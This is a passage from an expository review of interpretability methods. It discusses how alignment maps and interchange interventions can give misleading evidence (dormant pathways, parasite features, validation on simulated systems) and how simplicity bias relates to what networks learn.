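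### Re-expressing one variable at a time

We could also restrict what the map mixes together. In *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) start with a hidden state whose coordinates are divided into blocks, one for each variable of an algorithm. They ask which changes of coordinates preserve this arrangement, so that each variable still depends on its own group of coordinates and is still set by writing fixed values into that group.

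It has been proved that a change of coordinates is guaranteed to preserve every algorithm built on the blocks exactly when it re-expresses each block separately, by any invertible function, linear or not, and then at most reorders the coordinates. Several methods for learning representations recover blocks only up to such changes, a property called block identifiability. Two trained models may therefore represent the same concept with different internal coordinates, but interventions on the whole block keep their meaning.

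Their example of a harmful change replaces two binary variables (*x*₁, *x*₂) with (*x*₁ XOR *x*₂, *x*₂), where XOR is 1 if its inputs differ. Setting *x*₁ to 0 then means copying the second new coordinate into the first, so the value to write depends on the network's current state. The translated circuit has the same defect, because setting B1 to "different" means fixing D1 at 0 and making D2 indicate whether A3 and A4 differ. This dependence on the current state is a more specific objection than non-linearity.

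It isn't decisive, however, because a change that mixes blocks must break some algorithm but may leave the one we care about intact. Zaghw and colleagues give an example with blocks {*x*₁, *x*₂} and {*x*₃, *x*₄} and variables *x*₁ XOR *x*₂ and *x*₃ XOR *x*₄. Replacing *x*₁ with *x*₁ XOR *x*₃ and *x*₂ with *x*₂ XOR *x*₃ mixes the blocks, but both variables are unchanged because the two *x*₃ terms cancel in the first and the second isn't affected.

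The theorem also assumes the blocks are already chosen. If we treated each neuron as a block, we would have to reject the 20-degree rotation that recovers the two inputs in the earlier example, since it mixes two neurons. The theorem is therefore most useful for comparing descriptions of a network once we have reason to trust one of them.

Zaghw and colleagues illustrate the positive half of their result with small autoencoders, networks that compress data and then reconstruct it. Each had two blocks, and the data came from a known formula with two pairs of factors. They trained ten models besides the reference model and kept the four that reconstructed the data well enough. Edits to a concept in the reference model carried over to all four. The error against the correct edited data was between 0.009 and 0.012 on a normalised scale, compared with about 0.008 for ordinary reconstruction. The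 architecture matched the formula that generated the data, and they used labelled examples to identify the concepts, so the task was much easier than finding blocks in a language model.

### Reporting accuracy against complexity

Researchers could also allow non-linear maps but report how IIA changes as the maps get more complex. They would then have to decide how much accuracy justifies a given amount of complexity. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma and compare it to a dispute they consider unresolved, over how powerful a probe may be.

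They were inclined to think that the Pythia model encodes the name order linearly, because linear maps followed the model's progress more closely than the eight-layer RevNet did. But they say they can't turn this intuition into a formal argument.

The comparison with random weights gives at least a practical rule, which is to measure how far the trained network outscores an untrained one with the same kind of map. Researchers can report this difference without first deciding how heavily to penalize complex maps. An eight-layer RevNet scores nearly 100% both before and after training, so its score is almost no evidence of what the model learned. A one-layer RevNet that reaches 100% only late in training is much better evidence. The non-linear extensions of DAS from the benchmark competition need the same comparison with an untrained network.

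Complexity alone can't exclude every doubtful map. Specifying a two-input gate takes 4 bits by the earlier method of counting, so the map for the translated circuit is very short. The map is still suspicious because its one gate is also the last gate of the algorithm supposedly found in the network.

### Requiring the map to work on new inputs

Sutter and colleagues call the map in the proof "a form of extreme overfitting". In the 16-input example, the map would not assign coordinates to a seventeenth input. So it seems natural to require that a map learned on some inputs also work on others.

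How well a flexible map works on new inputs depends heavily on how different they are from the training inputs. The researchers measured all their main results on held-out examples, and the RevNets passed, even with random language models. But the held-out sentences could reuse names from the training set. When a further experiment used entirely different names in the training and test sets, IIA on the test set was low. This second test is more relevant, because a claim that a model represents the order of two names shouldn't depend on which names they are.

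Geiger, Harding and Icard give generalisation a somewhat different role. They accept that a network can implement an algorithm under any invertible map, because they want a minimal notion of implementation that guarantees control in principle. But they deny that every true claim of implementation is a good explanation. We see only a small sample of what a system does, we want to know how it will change with further training, and we usually can't list every case that a task includes. An algorithm helps with these problems only if the system treats new inputs as further instances of the same pattern. We have little reason to expect the system to do this if the map is foreign to how it works.

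The two papers disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Sutter and colleagues say causal abstraction becomes vacuous without assumptions about encoding, but Geiger, Harding and Icard say it remains a correct account of implementation. Both agree that a perfect score under an unrestricted map doesn't explain what a network will do next.

There is some evidence that restricted maps do better. Geiger, Harding and Icard cite work by Huang and colleagues (2025), who located variables using only linear maps and found that this helped them predict a model's behaviour on variants of a task where other prediction methods could fail. In one example, the task was to judge whether a price lay between two numbers, and the variant changed the currency from Canadian dollars to Turkish lira. This doesn't prove that linear maps are always right, and Geiger, Harding and Icard expect the best restriction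 to differ between brains and artificial networks, and from task to task.

Further learning could also show that the system doesn't work like the translated circuit. Suppose that the items are the digits 0 to 9, that D2 works as a table, and that the system must learn to handle an eleventh item in the second pair. This creates 21 new second pairs. The three-gate circuit has to learn only 21 comparisons to handle them correctly with all 100 first pairs, but the table needs 2,100 new rows, one for each combination of first and second pair. A researcher who trusted the translation would therefore expect the system to learn much faster than it does. If it did learn quickly, D2 would probably be comparing the pairs internally, and it would make sense to look for B2 inside D2.

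## Whether a successful intervention shows a variable the network uses

Even when the alignment map is restricted to rotations, as in distributed alignment search (DAS), it can give a perfect score for a variable that the network doesn't use. An interchange intervention puts the network into a state that combines activations from two runs. If the network never enters such a state on its own, its response shows what it can be made to do, but may reveal little about how it normally works.

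### A direction with two unrelated halves

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, explain how this can happen with swaps along a single direction. Let *v* be a vector of length 1, and let *p* be a hidden state's reading along *v*, the weighted sum that *v* specifies. The swap is

*h*_new = *h*_base + (*p*_source − *p*_base) *v*.

An intervention along *v* can have the intended effect only if the base and the source differ along *v* and a change along *v* can alter the output. But *v* can have both properties because it lies halfway between two directions that each have only one. The first is a disconnected direction, which separates the inputs but does not affect any later layer, and the second is a dormant direction, which has the same value on all the inputs but would steer the output if something activated it.

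Suppose a network tests whether two items match, and answers yes if its output is positive. A route that bypasses the layer we are studying adds 3 to the output for a match and −3 for a mismatch. The layer itself has two neurons. The first is 1 for a match and −1 for a mismatch, but no later layer uses it. The second is 0 on every input, but a later layer multiplies it by 10 and adds the result to the output.

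Suppose the base is a mismatch, with hidden state (−1, 0), and the source is a match, with hidden state (1, 0). Their readings along the diagonal *v* = (0.71, 0.71) are −0.71 and 0.71, a difference of 1.41. The swap adds 1.41 × *v*, or (1, 1), to the base state, giving (0, 1). The second neuron then contributes 10, so the total is −3 + 10 = 7 and the answer changes to yes. The reverse swap, with the match as the base, gives (0, −1) and a total of −7, so that answer changes too. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is 100%.

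Copying both neurons from the source has no effect, because it leaves the second neuron at 0. IIA for the whole layer is therefore 50%, the same as with no intervention. One direction in the layer seems to carry a variable that the whole layer does not.

Makelov and colleagues expect this to be common in a transformer's MLP layers, which expand the hidden state into a longer vector, apply a nonlinear function and compress the result. The compression discards many directions of the longer vector, so there are many disconnected directions. Makelov and colleagues found a real example in indirect object identification, the task with two names and a gift. DAS found a direction in one MLP layer that seemed to encode the position of the names, although earlier work on the task had concluded that this layer contributes almost nothing.

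Makelov and colleagues also connect the illusion to fact editing, in which researchers slightly change one layer's weights to alter a model's output about a landmark, for example. Other researchers had found that such edits work whether or not the edited weights seem to store the fact. Makelov and colleagues show that a swap along one direction is roughly equivalent to a simple edit of this kind. An edit can therefore succeed by activating a dormant pathway, so its success doesn't show where the model stored the fact.

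### Whether an ignored half is a problem

One can also describe the two-neuron example without a dormant pathway. The directions (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71) both separate matches from mismatches, and both affect the output, but their effects cancel on every ordinary input. A swap along one of them stops the effects from cancelling. Makelov and colleagues accept that this description is mathematically equivalent, but they find it implausible as an account of what networks do, because almost every MLP layer between two communicating components would then contain a pair of directions whose effects cancel exactly.

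Wu and colleagues published a reply in 2024. According to Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, they argued that a network may write a real variable along a direction that later layers only partly read. A swap that involves an ignored direction is then nothing unusual. (The dispute was not between fixed camps. Atticus Geiger, one of the inventors of DAS, was an author of the reply and also of the later conference version of Makelov's paper.)

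A small change to the example shows that the reply is right about this. Suppose both neurons are 1 for a match and −1 for a mismatch, later layers still read only the second one, and there is no other route to the answer. The network now writes its variable along the diagonal, so the diagonal is a sensible direction to swap, even though the first neuron's half of the swap has no effect. The table compares the two networks, in per cent.

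| Test | Dormant pathway | Variable in use |
|---|---|---|
| IIA, swapping along the diagonal | 100 | 100 |
| IIA, swapping both neurons | 50 | 100 |
| IIA, swapping only the neuron that later layers read | 50 | 100 |
| Correct answers with the diagonal set to zero | 0 | 50 |
| Correct answers with both neurons set to zero | 100 | 50 |

The networks give the same result in the top row but different results in the next two. If the swap stops working when we remove the ignored part of the direction, that part was supplying the information; if the swap still works, it was harmless.

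Erasing a direction can make a network fail even when the network doesn't need that direction. Setting only the diagonal to zero makes the network with the dormant pathway get every answer wrong, because it upsets the balance and leaves the second neuron at −0.5 for a match and 0.5 for a mismatch. Erasing both neurons shows that the network can do without them.

### Activations outside their normal range

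In 2025, Grant and colleagues asked whether an intervention produces activations that the network never produces by itself. According to Sutter and colleagues, Grant's group calls such activations divergent and distinguishes harmless divergence, which affects only what later layers ignore, from pernicious divergence, which switches on behaviour that is normally inactive. In the two-neuron example, ordinary inputs produce only the states (1, 0) and (−1, 0), but the swap produces (0, 1). The 0 in the first neuron is harmless, and the 1 in the second is pernicious.

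In the hand-built equality network, by contrast, the swap described earlier produced a state that the network also reaches without intervention. It put 1, 0, 0, 1 into the first layer, and the network computes those same values on the ordinary input 1, 0, 0, 1. Divergence can also make a swap fail when the network does use the variable. This happened in the network that should answer yes only to 1, 1, where a swap combined two values that never occur together.

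Comparing swapped states with ordinary ones is therefore a useful check, but it won't catch every false success. A direction that is dormant for one set of inputs may be active for another, so the swapped state may be one that often occurs in the network, but never with the first set.

### Gender in control of verbs

Sutter and colleagues build their general account around this possibility, starting with a thought experiment about a language model that makes verbs agree with their subjects in number. We add a neuron that is −1 for masculine subjects and 1 for feminine ones, and connect its output to nothing, so the model behaves exactly as before. A map can still combine this neuron with the direction that controls whether the verb is singular or plural. In the new coordinates, replacing "the man" with "the woman" changes "is" to "are", as if the model made verbs agree with their subjects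 in gender, which English speakers don't do.

They call the result a parasite feature. Its definition has two parts, and each uses a threshold.

A direction is discriminative if there is a threshold δ_disc such that every input with the property has a reading above δ_disc and every input without it has a reading below −δ_disc.

A steering direction controls the output. The network gives one kind of output whenever the reading is above some threshold δ_steer and the other kind whenever it is below −δ_steer.

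An alignment map finds a parasite feature if it uses a discriminative direction to push hidden states along a steering direction, and the two directions are causally independent in the network. Sutter and colleagues admit that independence is hard to define, but they think either of two conditions is normally sufficient. The directions can concern unrelated properties of the training data, such as gender and verb number, or moving along one can leave the boundary set by the other unchanged. Unlike the illusion in Makelov's paper, a parasite feature doesn't need a direction that later layers ignore. The network may use the gender direction for something else, such as choosing "he" or "she".

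### When a linear map can connect them

Their main theorem gives conditions under which some invertible linear map will always make the connection. It requires a discriminative direction, a steering direction that doesn't coincide with it, and enough separation:

gap / spread > (max + δ_steer) / (2δ_disc).

The gap is the smallest distance between an ordinary reading along the steering direction and a steering threshold. The spread is the largest difference between two inputs of the same class along the discriminative direction, and max is the largest absolute value of an ordinary reading along the steering direction.

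The proof works because a linear map can read along one direction and write along another, with any amplification. Suppose the two directions are perpendicular. Discriminative readings lie between 0.9 and 1.1 for one class and between −1.1 and −0.9 for the other. Steering readings lie between −1 and 1, and the output changes only beyond −3 or 3. A move of more than 4 along the steering direction is therefore always enough to change the output, and a move of less than 2 never is. Discriminative readings differ by at least 1.8 between classes and by at most 0.2 within a class, so any amplification between about 2.2 (4 / 1.8) and 10 (2 / 0.2) will work. With an amplification of 5, a source from the other class moves the base by at least 9, and a source from the same class moves it by at most 1.

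The conditions don't require the network itself to connect the two directions. The theorem therefore covers the parasitic cases as well as the real ones, and a perfect score isn't enough to tell them apart.

Rotations are less prone to this problem but can still have it. A rotation must read and write along the same direction, so it can't amplify. The corresponding theorem requires that δ_disc exceed max + δ_steer and that inputs of the same class not vary too much. The numerical example doesn't meet the first condition, since 0.9 is far below 4. The theorem does apply to the two-neuron example, where δ_disc is about 1, the second neuron is always 0, and a value of 0.3 is enough to steer.

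### Two trained models

Sutter and colleagues looked for parasites in practice using maps only slightly more flexible than those of DAS. Each map rotates the hidden state, then applies an invertible linear function to the first two coordinates and swaps the first of them. They applied these maps to the residual stream, the running total that each layer of a transformer adds to. Makelov and colleagues had considered that location less prone to illusions than the inside of an MLP layer.

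The first experiment was the gender task in Pythia-1B, a language model that handles ordinary subject-verb agreement well. All the subjects were singular. The maps had to learn from 400 sentence pairs that masculine subjects take a singular verb and feminine subjects a plural one, and were tested on 50 new pairs. Plain rotations had some effect. The more flexible maps had a strong effect across layers, although it is implausible that Pythia uses gender to choose between singular and plural verbs.

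Sutter and colleagues repeated the task in two other models, scoring each map by the logarithm of the factor by which it shifts the odds between the two kinds of verb. In Qwen2-1.5B, the best layer scored 2.83 with the flexible maps and 2.03 with rotations, which are factors of about 17 and 8. In GPT-2 Medium, rotations did as well as the flexible maps, scoring 2.53 against 2.46. Standard DAS may therefore find parasites by itself in that model, though they leave the question open.

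The second experiment matters more because it concerns a variable that researchers had seriously proposed. The benchmark by Mueller and colleagues tested whether Llama 3.1 8B carries a 1 when it adds two-digit numbers, and DAS found at best faint signs of it. With the new maps, at least 96.6% of carry swaps at layer 20 succeeded on sums held out of training. A successful swap of the carry from 18 + 11 into 27 + 64, for example, changes the answer from 91 to 81.

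Someone who looked only at this score could reasonably conclude that DAS had been too restrictive and that the carry had finally turned up.

### Looking at the whole landscape

The maps single out two coordinates, so Sutter and colleagues could plot what the network does at every point in the plane those coordinates define. For each point, they took a random test prompt, moved its coordinates to that point and recorded how the output changed.

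For actual number agreement in Pythia, singular subjects lie in the region that produces singular verbs, and plural subjects in the region that produces plural verbs. In the gender task, masculine and feminine subjects are well separated along one diagonal, but they all lie in a middle zone where moving a prompt doesn't change the output. The zones that produce plural or singular verbs lie at the two ends of the other diagonal. The carry has the same layout. Sums that need a carry and sums that don't both lie in the middle, with zones that add or subtract 10 on either side.

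So if we moved a sum with a carry to where sums without a carry naturally lie, the answer should stay the same. The swap succeeds only because it changes one coordinate but not the other, which moves the prompt into one of the outer zones. Swapping only one of the two directions had the same effect in the two-neuron example.

Sutter and colleagues also trained the maps to change the answer by each amount from 1 to 9, using the same distinction between sums with and without a carry. Every amount worked at least 96.6% of the time. No sensible method of addition adds 7 when the units overflow, so the maps' success at adding 10 is weak evidence that the network uses the schoolbook method.

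Removing the two coordinates completely lowered Llama's accuracy at addition from 99.1% to 98.8%. Removing random two-dimensional subspaces at the same layer left it at 99.12% ± 0.13 over ten trials. The drop is slightly larger than for a random subspace, so these coordinates may contribute a little. But if all units digits are equally likely, 45% of sums need a carry, so a model that had lost its only carry variable should get far more than 1% of its sums wrong.

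Sutter and colleagues caution that networks can compensate for a missing component, so a small drop doesn't fully establish that the component was unused. They add that the model may still have a carry variable in a non-linear form that none of these maps could find. They have undermined only the evidence for this particular location and direction. The verdict also depends more on the landscape and the absurd variants than it does in the gender task, because carrying and adding 10 are related properties of arithmetic.

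The problem may extend beyond alignment maps. Sutter and colleagues speculate that a probe could happen to find a direction that also steers some unrelated output, and that a sparse autoencoder could merge a discriminative direction and a steering direction into one feature.

### Testing the tests on systems with known explanations

Researchers can't check a high-scoring explanation of a language model against a known correct one. The neuroscientists Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording avoided this problem in 2017 by applying their field's standard methods to a microprocessor, whose organisation is known, and the methods failed to recover that organisation. Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) use the same idea in *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* to test the measures by which researchers judge explanations.

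They assembled ten simulated systems whose high-level explanations are uncontroversial. These include a gas of interacting particles explained by the gas laws, populations of individual predators and prey explained by a pair of equations, and a processor explained by its logic gates. Another is a small transformer whose exact weights a compiler produced from a written program. For each system, they built the map from the detailed simulation to the explanation by hand, and added versions with wrong explanations. A good measure should give a low error to the right explanation and a high error to the wrong ones.

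One study compared more than thirty measures of whether an explanation of a system is right. Some check only whether the explanation gives the right outputs, some check how outputs respond to changes in the inputs, and others look at the information in the system's internal states, as a probe does. Only measures based on interventions reliably separated right from wrong explanations, and not all of those did.

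Compression scores were not reliable either. Several were based on the information bottleneck, a framework that rewards a representation for discarding detail about the input while keeping what predicts the output. These gave high errors even to correct explanations. Another score compares how much the compressed size of each model's output changes after a small change in the input. Méloux and colleagues conclude that compression can be a useful diagnostic but is not a criterion of validity. Their result is a reason not to test an explanation by compression alone, but it doesn't count against every version of the description-length view, because none of these scores measures the length of a description of the mechanism. Bushnaq and colleagues tried to shorten that description by decomposing a network's weights.

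### Six wrong explanations that look right

The most informative part of the study is a set of six small cases. In each, the wrong explanation matches the system's ordinary behaviour or fails only under particular interventions. The last three columns show which measures detected the error.

| What is wrong with the explanation | IIA | Interventions on mapped parts | Interventions on unmapped parts too |
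|---|---|---|---|
| It omits a resource that affects how many prey survive | no | no | yes |
| It omits a backup path that two supposedly idle parts can activate | no | no | yes |
| It gives an intermediate variable the wrong value and corrects for this later | no | yes | yes |
| It says that *m* causes *y*, when *x* causes both separately | yes | yes | yes |
| It is wrong only about a state that ordinary inputs never produce | yes | yes | yes |
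| It says that *x* causes *m* and *y* separately, when *m* causes *y* | no | yes | yes |

The third case shows that IIA can miss a difference in the value of an internal variable, because it compares only outputs. The system doubles its input to get *m*, then adds 3. The explanation triples the input to get *m*, then takes two thirds of *m* and adds 3. If we swap *m* from a run with input 4 into any other run, *m* becomes 8 in the system and 12 in the explanation, but both output 11. If we instead set *m* to 6 in both, the system outputs 9 and the explanation outputs 7.

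Some of IIA's other results are harder to understand from its definition. Swapping *m* should reveal the sixth error, because the swap changes *y* in the system but not in the explanation, but it should not reveal the fifth, because ordinary runs don't produce the disputed state. Noise in the simulations or implementation details may explain these results, so the third case is safer to learn from.

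### The Causal Abstraction Error

The measure that detected all six errors is the Causal Abstraction Error, or CAE, which Méloux and colleagues propose in the same work. It turns the definition of causal abstraction into a score by measuring the distance *D* between the results of matching interventions:

CAE = average of *D*(explanation's result, translated result of the system).

The CAE is an average over many interventions, some of which change several variables at once. One can choose values for the explanation's variables and find system states that match them, or choose system states and translate them into values for those variables. A CAE of zero means that the explanation and the system gave matching results for every tested intervention.

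CAE differs in how it treats the parts that the explanation leaves out. Leaving a part out amounts to claiming that it doesn't matter, so some of the interventions overwrite unmapped parts with random values. In the backup path example, the output is 1 if *m* is 1 or if the idle parts *a* and *b* differ. Normally *a* and *b* are both 0 and the path does nothing. Setting *a* to 1 while *m* is 0 changes the output from 0 to 1, which the explanation can't account for.

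The same test would expose the dormant pathway in the two-neuron example. Saying that the answer depends only on the diagonal implies that the other route doesn't matter, but changing that route's contribution from 3 to −3 flips the answer. The test would be harder to apply in large language models, because someone who locates one variable seldom claims that the rest of the network doesn't matter.

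Random values can also make a correct explanation look wrong. In the case of the unreachable state, overwriting unmapped parts sometimes pushed the system into that state, which raised the correct explanation's error and made the wrong one harder to pick out. This is another instance of the problem of divergent activations, which CAE has no general way to solve.

CAE also measures degrees of error, which is useful because few explanations are exactly right. At low density, the ideal gas law had an error of 0.023 and the more detailed Van der Waals equation had 0.014. As the density rose, the error of the ideal gas law grew steadily, while that of the Van der Waals equation stayed below 0.05 up to much higher densities, though both failed once the gas was dense enough.

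For most systems, about 30 interventions were enough to tell a wrong explanation from a right one nearly every time. The number depends mainly on how rare the error is. Méloux and colleagues checked this with compiled transformers that rank the numbers in a list of length *ℓ*. The wrong explanation failed only when the first number was the smallest, which happens in one list out of *ℓ*, and detecting the error 95% of the time took about 2.5*ℓ* interventions. By the same reasoning, detecting an error that appears on one input in a thousand would take about 2,500 interventions.

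The benchmark is a much easier test than a trained language model would be. Its systems are idealised, people who already knew the answer built the maps, and the one neural network came from a compiler. At most two of the ten systems have any unmapped parts, so the evidence for testing those parts comes mainly from small cases the researchers designed for that purpose. CAE also takes the map as given. Méloux and colleagues say that it doesn't prevent someone from contriving a map complicated enough to pass, which is the problem raised by the theorem on unrestricted maps.

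### Checks for a careful study

The most useful addition to an interchange experiment is probably a control variable that the network could not plausibly use. Researchers train the same kind of map, at the same layer and with the same amount of data, to make gender control verb number or to make a carry add 7. The score for the real hypothesis is then evidence only to the extent that it exceeds the score for the absurd one. Hewitt and Liang's random labels provide the same kind of control for probes. The extra computing time is modest. Sutter and colleagues needed two minutes per layer on one graphics processor for the gender task, and 95 minutes for the carry.

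Testing on new words is still necessary, but it cannot replace such controls. In another experiment by Sutter and colleagues, Llama judged the sentiment of sentences such as "The breakfast was impressive and rewarding". The researchers trained a map to make the topic, food or entertainment, control the judgement. On nouns and adjectives not used to train the map, the intervention made the target answer about 37 times more probable relative to the alternative. A parasitic map can generalise to new words because the network represents topic and sentiment consistently across words.

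If swapping along a direction outperforms the controls, the experimenter should repeat the swap on the whole subspace containing that direction, and again without the part that later layers ignore. The swapped states should also lie among those that ordinary inputs produce. If the map has only two or three coordinates, the experimenter can check most of this at once by plotting the network's output over them and seeing whether inputs lie where the network produces the matching outputs.

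Erasing the subspace shows whether the network needs it, provided that the experimenter removes all of it, compares the result with erasing random subspaces of the same size, and checks whether other components compensate. If the explanation is complete, random changes to the parts of the network it leaves out should not affect the output. The number of swaps also limits the conclusion, since even 300 swaps without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 1%.

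The strongest evidence that a network uses a variable comes from outside the search for it. Makelov and colleagues also used DAS to find a direction in the residual stream for the position of the names, and they trust that result. Researchers had already traced by hand how the model moves this information between its components, so there was reason to expect the variable there before anyone trained a map to find it.

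## Whether the simplest account is the true one

Simplicity has already decided several close cases. It favoured the three-gate circuit over the table once items could take three or more values. It was also a reason to say that a network misrepresents 3 and 8 as the same, rather than that it correctly tracks "the same, or 3 followed by 8". These conclusions are about the network only if a simpler account of it is more likely to be true.

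People may prefer a simple account for three reasons. It is easier to use. It is less likely to fit the evidence by luck, because a complicated account can be adjusted to match accidents in the cases tested. And the network itself may be simple, because training favours simple solutions. One of these reasons can hold without the others. A metro map, for example, is easy to use partly because it distorts distances.

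### Easy to use, within limits

If two accounts are equally accurate, using the simpler one needs no justification. But researchers usually check accuracy on one kind of input and then rely on the account for others. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2023) tests this practice by simplifying part of a trained network and comparing the simplified network's predictions with the original's on familiar and unfamiliar inputs.

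Their main networks were two-layer transformers trained to close brackets on 200,000 balanced strings, with 20 types of bracket nested at most ten deep. The researchers scored predictions of closing brackets that came at least ten positions after their opening ones. The networks were almost perfect on new patterns of nesting, and right about 75% of the time on strings nested more deeply than in training.

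The networks seemed to compute the depth of nesting in the first layer and then, in the second, look back for the most recent opening bracket at the matching depth. An attention head computes a query vector for the current position and a key vector for each position it could attend to, and it attends most to the positions whose keys best match the query. Friedman and colleagues took these vectors, which had 32 entries each, and kept only the few directions along which they varied most, a common way to make hidden states simple enough to plot.

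With just four directions, the simplified network matched nearly 100% of the original's predictions on strings whose nesting patterns had appeared in training. On new patterns, its predictions differed considerably from the original's, which were still almost all correct. The simplified vectors captured coarse features, such as whether the depth was odd or even. That is enough to identify the depth in a string nested only two deep, but in one nested eight deep, an odd depth could be 1, 3, 5 or 7. The discarded directions had looked unimportant on easy strings, but the network needed them on harder ones.

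Another simplification erred in the opposite direction. Forcing the second-layer head to attend to a single position left the predictions almost unchanged, except on more deeply nested strings, where the simplified network did slightly better than the original. Anyone relying on the simplified network would have overestimated how well the original handles deeper nesting.

Similar gaps appeared in four-layer transformers trained to predict the next character of Java code. Simplified versions of the networks matched the originals less often on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on new Java functions. The gap was especially large when a network had to repeat a name from earlier in the function. Reducing one attention head to 16 dimensions cut agreement on the characters in repeated names to 75% for Java and to as little as 61% for the other languages. More deeply nested Java showed no clear gap, possibly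 because nearby text in real code already indicates which bracket comes next.

These were small networks, and the researchers simplified one component at a time. They say that fitting the simplification to more varied inputs might narrow some of the gaps, but a direction that varies little can still matter. They also cite a precedent from neuroscience, in which some retinal cells respond only to an object that moves differently from its background. Experiments with simple bars and grids could never have revealed what those cells do. Ease of use is therefore a good reason to work with a simple account on the kinds of input that researchers have checked, but not a reason to trust it on other kinds.

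### Networks that favour simple functions

Experiments support the claim that networks themselves are simple. The usual measure of simplicity is Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that computes a function. No method can calculate it for every function, so researchers estimate it by compressing a list of the function's outputs.

Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, studied networks with seven binary inputs and one binary output. Such a network has 128 possible inputs, so it can compute any of 2¹²⁸, or about 3 × 10³⁸, functions. The researchers set the weights of a ten-layer network at random 100 million times and recorded which function it computed each time. Simple functions came up far more often than complex ones. Earlier work had found that the probability of a function *f* obeys a bound of roughly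 the form

*P*(*f*) ≲ 2^(−*aK*(*f*) + *b*),

where *K*(*f*) is its estimated complexity and *a* and *b* are constants. This tendency is called simplicity bias.

Researchers had struggled to show that the bias toward simple functions matters for learning, because nobody could change it much. Mingard and colleagues changed it in networks that use the nonlinear function tanh, where larger random starting weights weaken the bias. They trained strongly and weakly biased networks on 64 of a target function's 128 answers until the networks got all 64 right, then tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions agree with the training answers, and one picked at random does no better on average than guessing on the rest. The strongly biased networks made far fewer errors than the weakly biased ones when the target function was simple, but both did badly when it was very complex.

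The researchers estimate that even in the weakly biased networks, the simplest functions were about 10²⁵ times as probable as the average function. That wasn't enough to offset the number of complex functions, because the number of functions with complexity *K* grows as 2^*K*. If the probability of each function falls as 2^(−*K*), the two trends cancel and every level of complexity is about equally likely overall. If it falls only as 2^(−*K*/2), functions of complexity 40 are together about 1,000 times as likely as functions of complexity 20.

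Training seems to preserve the bias, even though trained weights are not random. The preprint of the same study, *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2023), multiplied the probability that random weights produce a function of a given complexity by how well functions of that complexity fit the training data. The result predicted the main trends in the functions that training found.

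The simplicity bias formula gives only an upper limit on probability. *Exploring Simplicity Bias in 1D Dynamical Systems*, which discusses similar limits for many kinds of system, notes that many simple outputs are improbable. So although a common function is probably simple, an interpreter can't conclude that a function is common because it is simple.

The bias can also favour a surface pattern over an abstract variable. In the strongly biased networks, the function that training found most often was typically simpler than the target. Suppose that the second pair matches in every training example for the equality task. The right answer then always equals B1, "first pair same", so a network can fit the data without comparing the second pair. Simplicity bias would make that network more likely, and it would lack B2.

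### Small weights and short programs

A theorem published in 2026 relates simplicity to the size of a network's weights. Many training procedures include weight decay, which shrinks every weight a little at each step, and networks trained this way tend to generalise better. Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, proves that for one class of networks, the smallest weights that can compute a function are closely tied to its shortest program. These networks apply the same block of layers repeatedly, can use as much memory as they need, and have weights that are all multiples of some small number δ. The theorem says that

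(smallest possible Σ|θᵢ|^*p*) / δ^*p* ~ *K*(*f*) / log₂ *K*(*f*),

where the θᵢ are the weights, *p* is any fixed number of at least 1, and ~ means that the ratio of the two sides approaches 1 as *K*(*f*) grows. If every non-zero weight is δ or −δ, the left side simply counts the non-zero weights.

The first half of the proof describes a network with a program. If the network has *n* non-zero weights, listing each one's position takes about log₂ *n* bits, so the shortest program for the function can't be much longer than *n* log₂ *n* bits. The second half builds a network from a program. It stores the program's bits in the pattern of zero and non-zero weights, and adds a small circuit that reads the pattern and runs the program. If the shortest program is a million bits long, the formula gives about 50,000 non-zero weights, although it is exact only in the limit.

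The network in the second half of the proof would be hard for most researchers to interpret, because its weights are in effect a compressed file and a machine for running it. So although the theorem connects small weights to simple functions, it doesn't imply that a network with small weights stores each intermediate variable in its own readable place.

Musat also says that the theorem concerns the best possible network, not how training proceeds or whether it reaches that network. The theorem doesn't cover networks with a fixed number of layers either. Musat asked separately whether random weights favour short programs in these looped networks, as they favour simple functions in the networks that Mingard and colleagues studied, and the partial answer was no. If each weight is an independent random draw, then as the networks grow, either almost none have small weights or almost none ever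 produce an output.

### The choice of language

Even if training does favour simple functions, a group of philosophers disputes that this explains why networks generalise, though many researchers would say it does. The philosophers start from a 2017 experiment in which Zhang and colleagues trained image classifiers on randomly assigned labels. The networks fitted these labels almost perfectly, which showed that they were flexible enough to memorise noise. Networks of the same kind trained on the correct labels fitted those perfectly too, but also did well on new images. Fitting the training data perfectly without the expected failure on new data is known as benign interpolation.

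A popular explanation of why neural networks generalize is that many functions fit the training data perfectly, and training picks a simple one. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor*, argue that this explanation has a gap. In classical learning theory, a class of models is simple if it can't fit arbitrary data, and theorems show that a learner choosing from such a class will probably do about as well on new data as on old. The popular explanation relies instead on the simplicity of the individual model that training selects, and Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no comparable theorem for that. They think the word "simplicity" makes the substantive assumption that simple functions suit the data look like a familiar rule of method.

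Musat derives a limit on a network's errors that gets tighter as its weights get smaller. This may not be the missing theorem, because Sterkenburg and colleagues say of similar results that the limits are tight only if the functions that fit the data have short descriptions in the chosen code. That is again an assumption about the data, and they consider several defences of it, such as that the world is simple or that people collect and organise data in ways that leave simple patterns in it. A more modest defence applies only to particular domains, such as photographs, whose statistical structure may suit neural networks especially well.

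This gap matters less for interpretability than for explaining generalisation, because an interpreter only needs trained networks to be simple, whether or not simplicity is why they predict well. The larger difficulty is that the length of a description depends on the language it is written in. The exception for 3 and 8 added only 7 bits because the language already had a word for sameness. In a language with a single word for "same, or 3 followed by 8", describing sameness takes the 7 extra bits, because the description has to name the exception in order to exclude it.

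Defenders of Kolmogorov complexity reply that switching between general-purpose programming languages changes the length by at most a constant, the length of a program that translates one language into the other. That constant matters little for a program of a million bits, but it can be larger than a difference of 7 bits, or than the difference between 16 bits for the binary table and 22 for the circuit.

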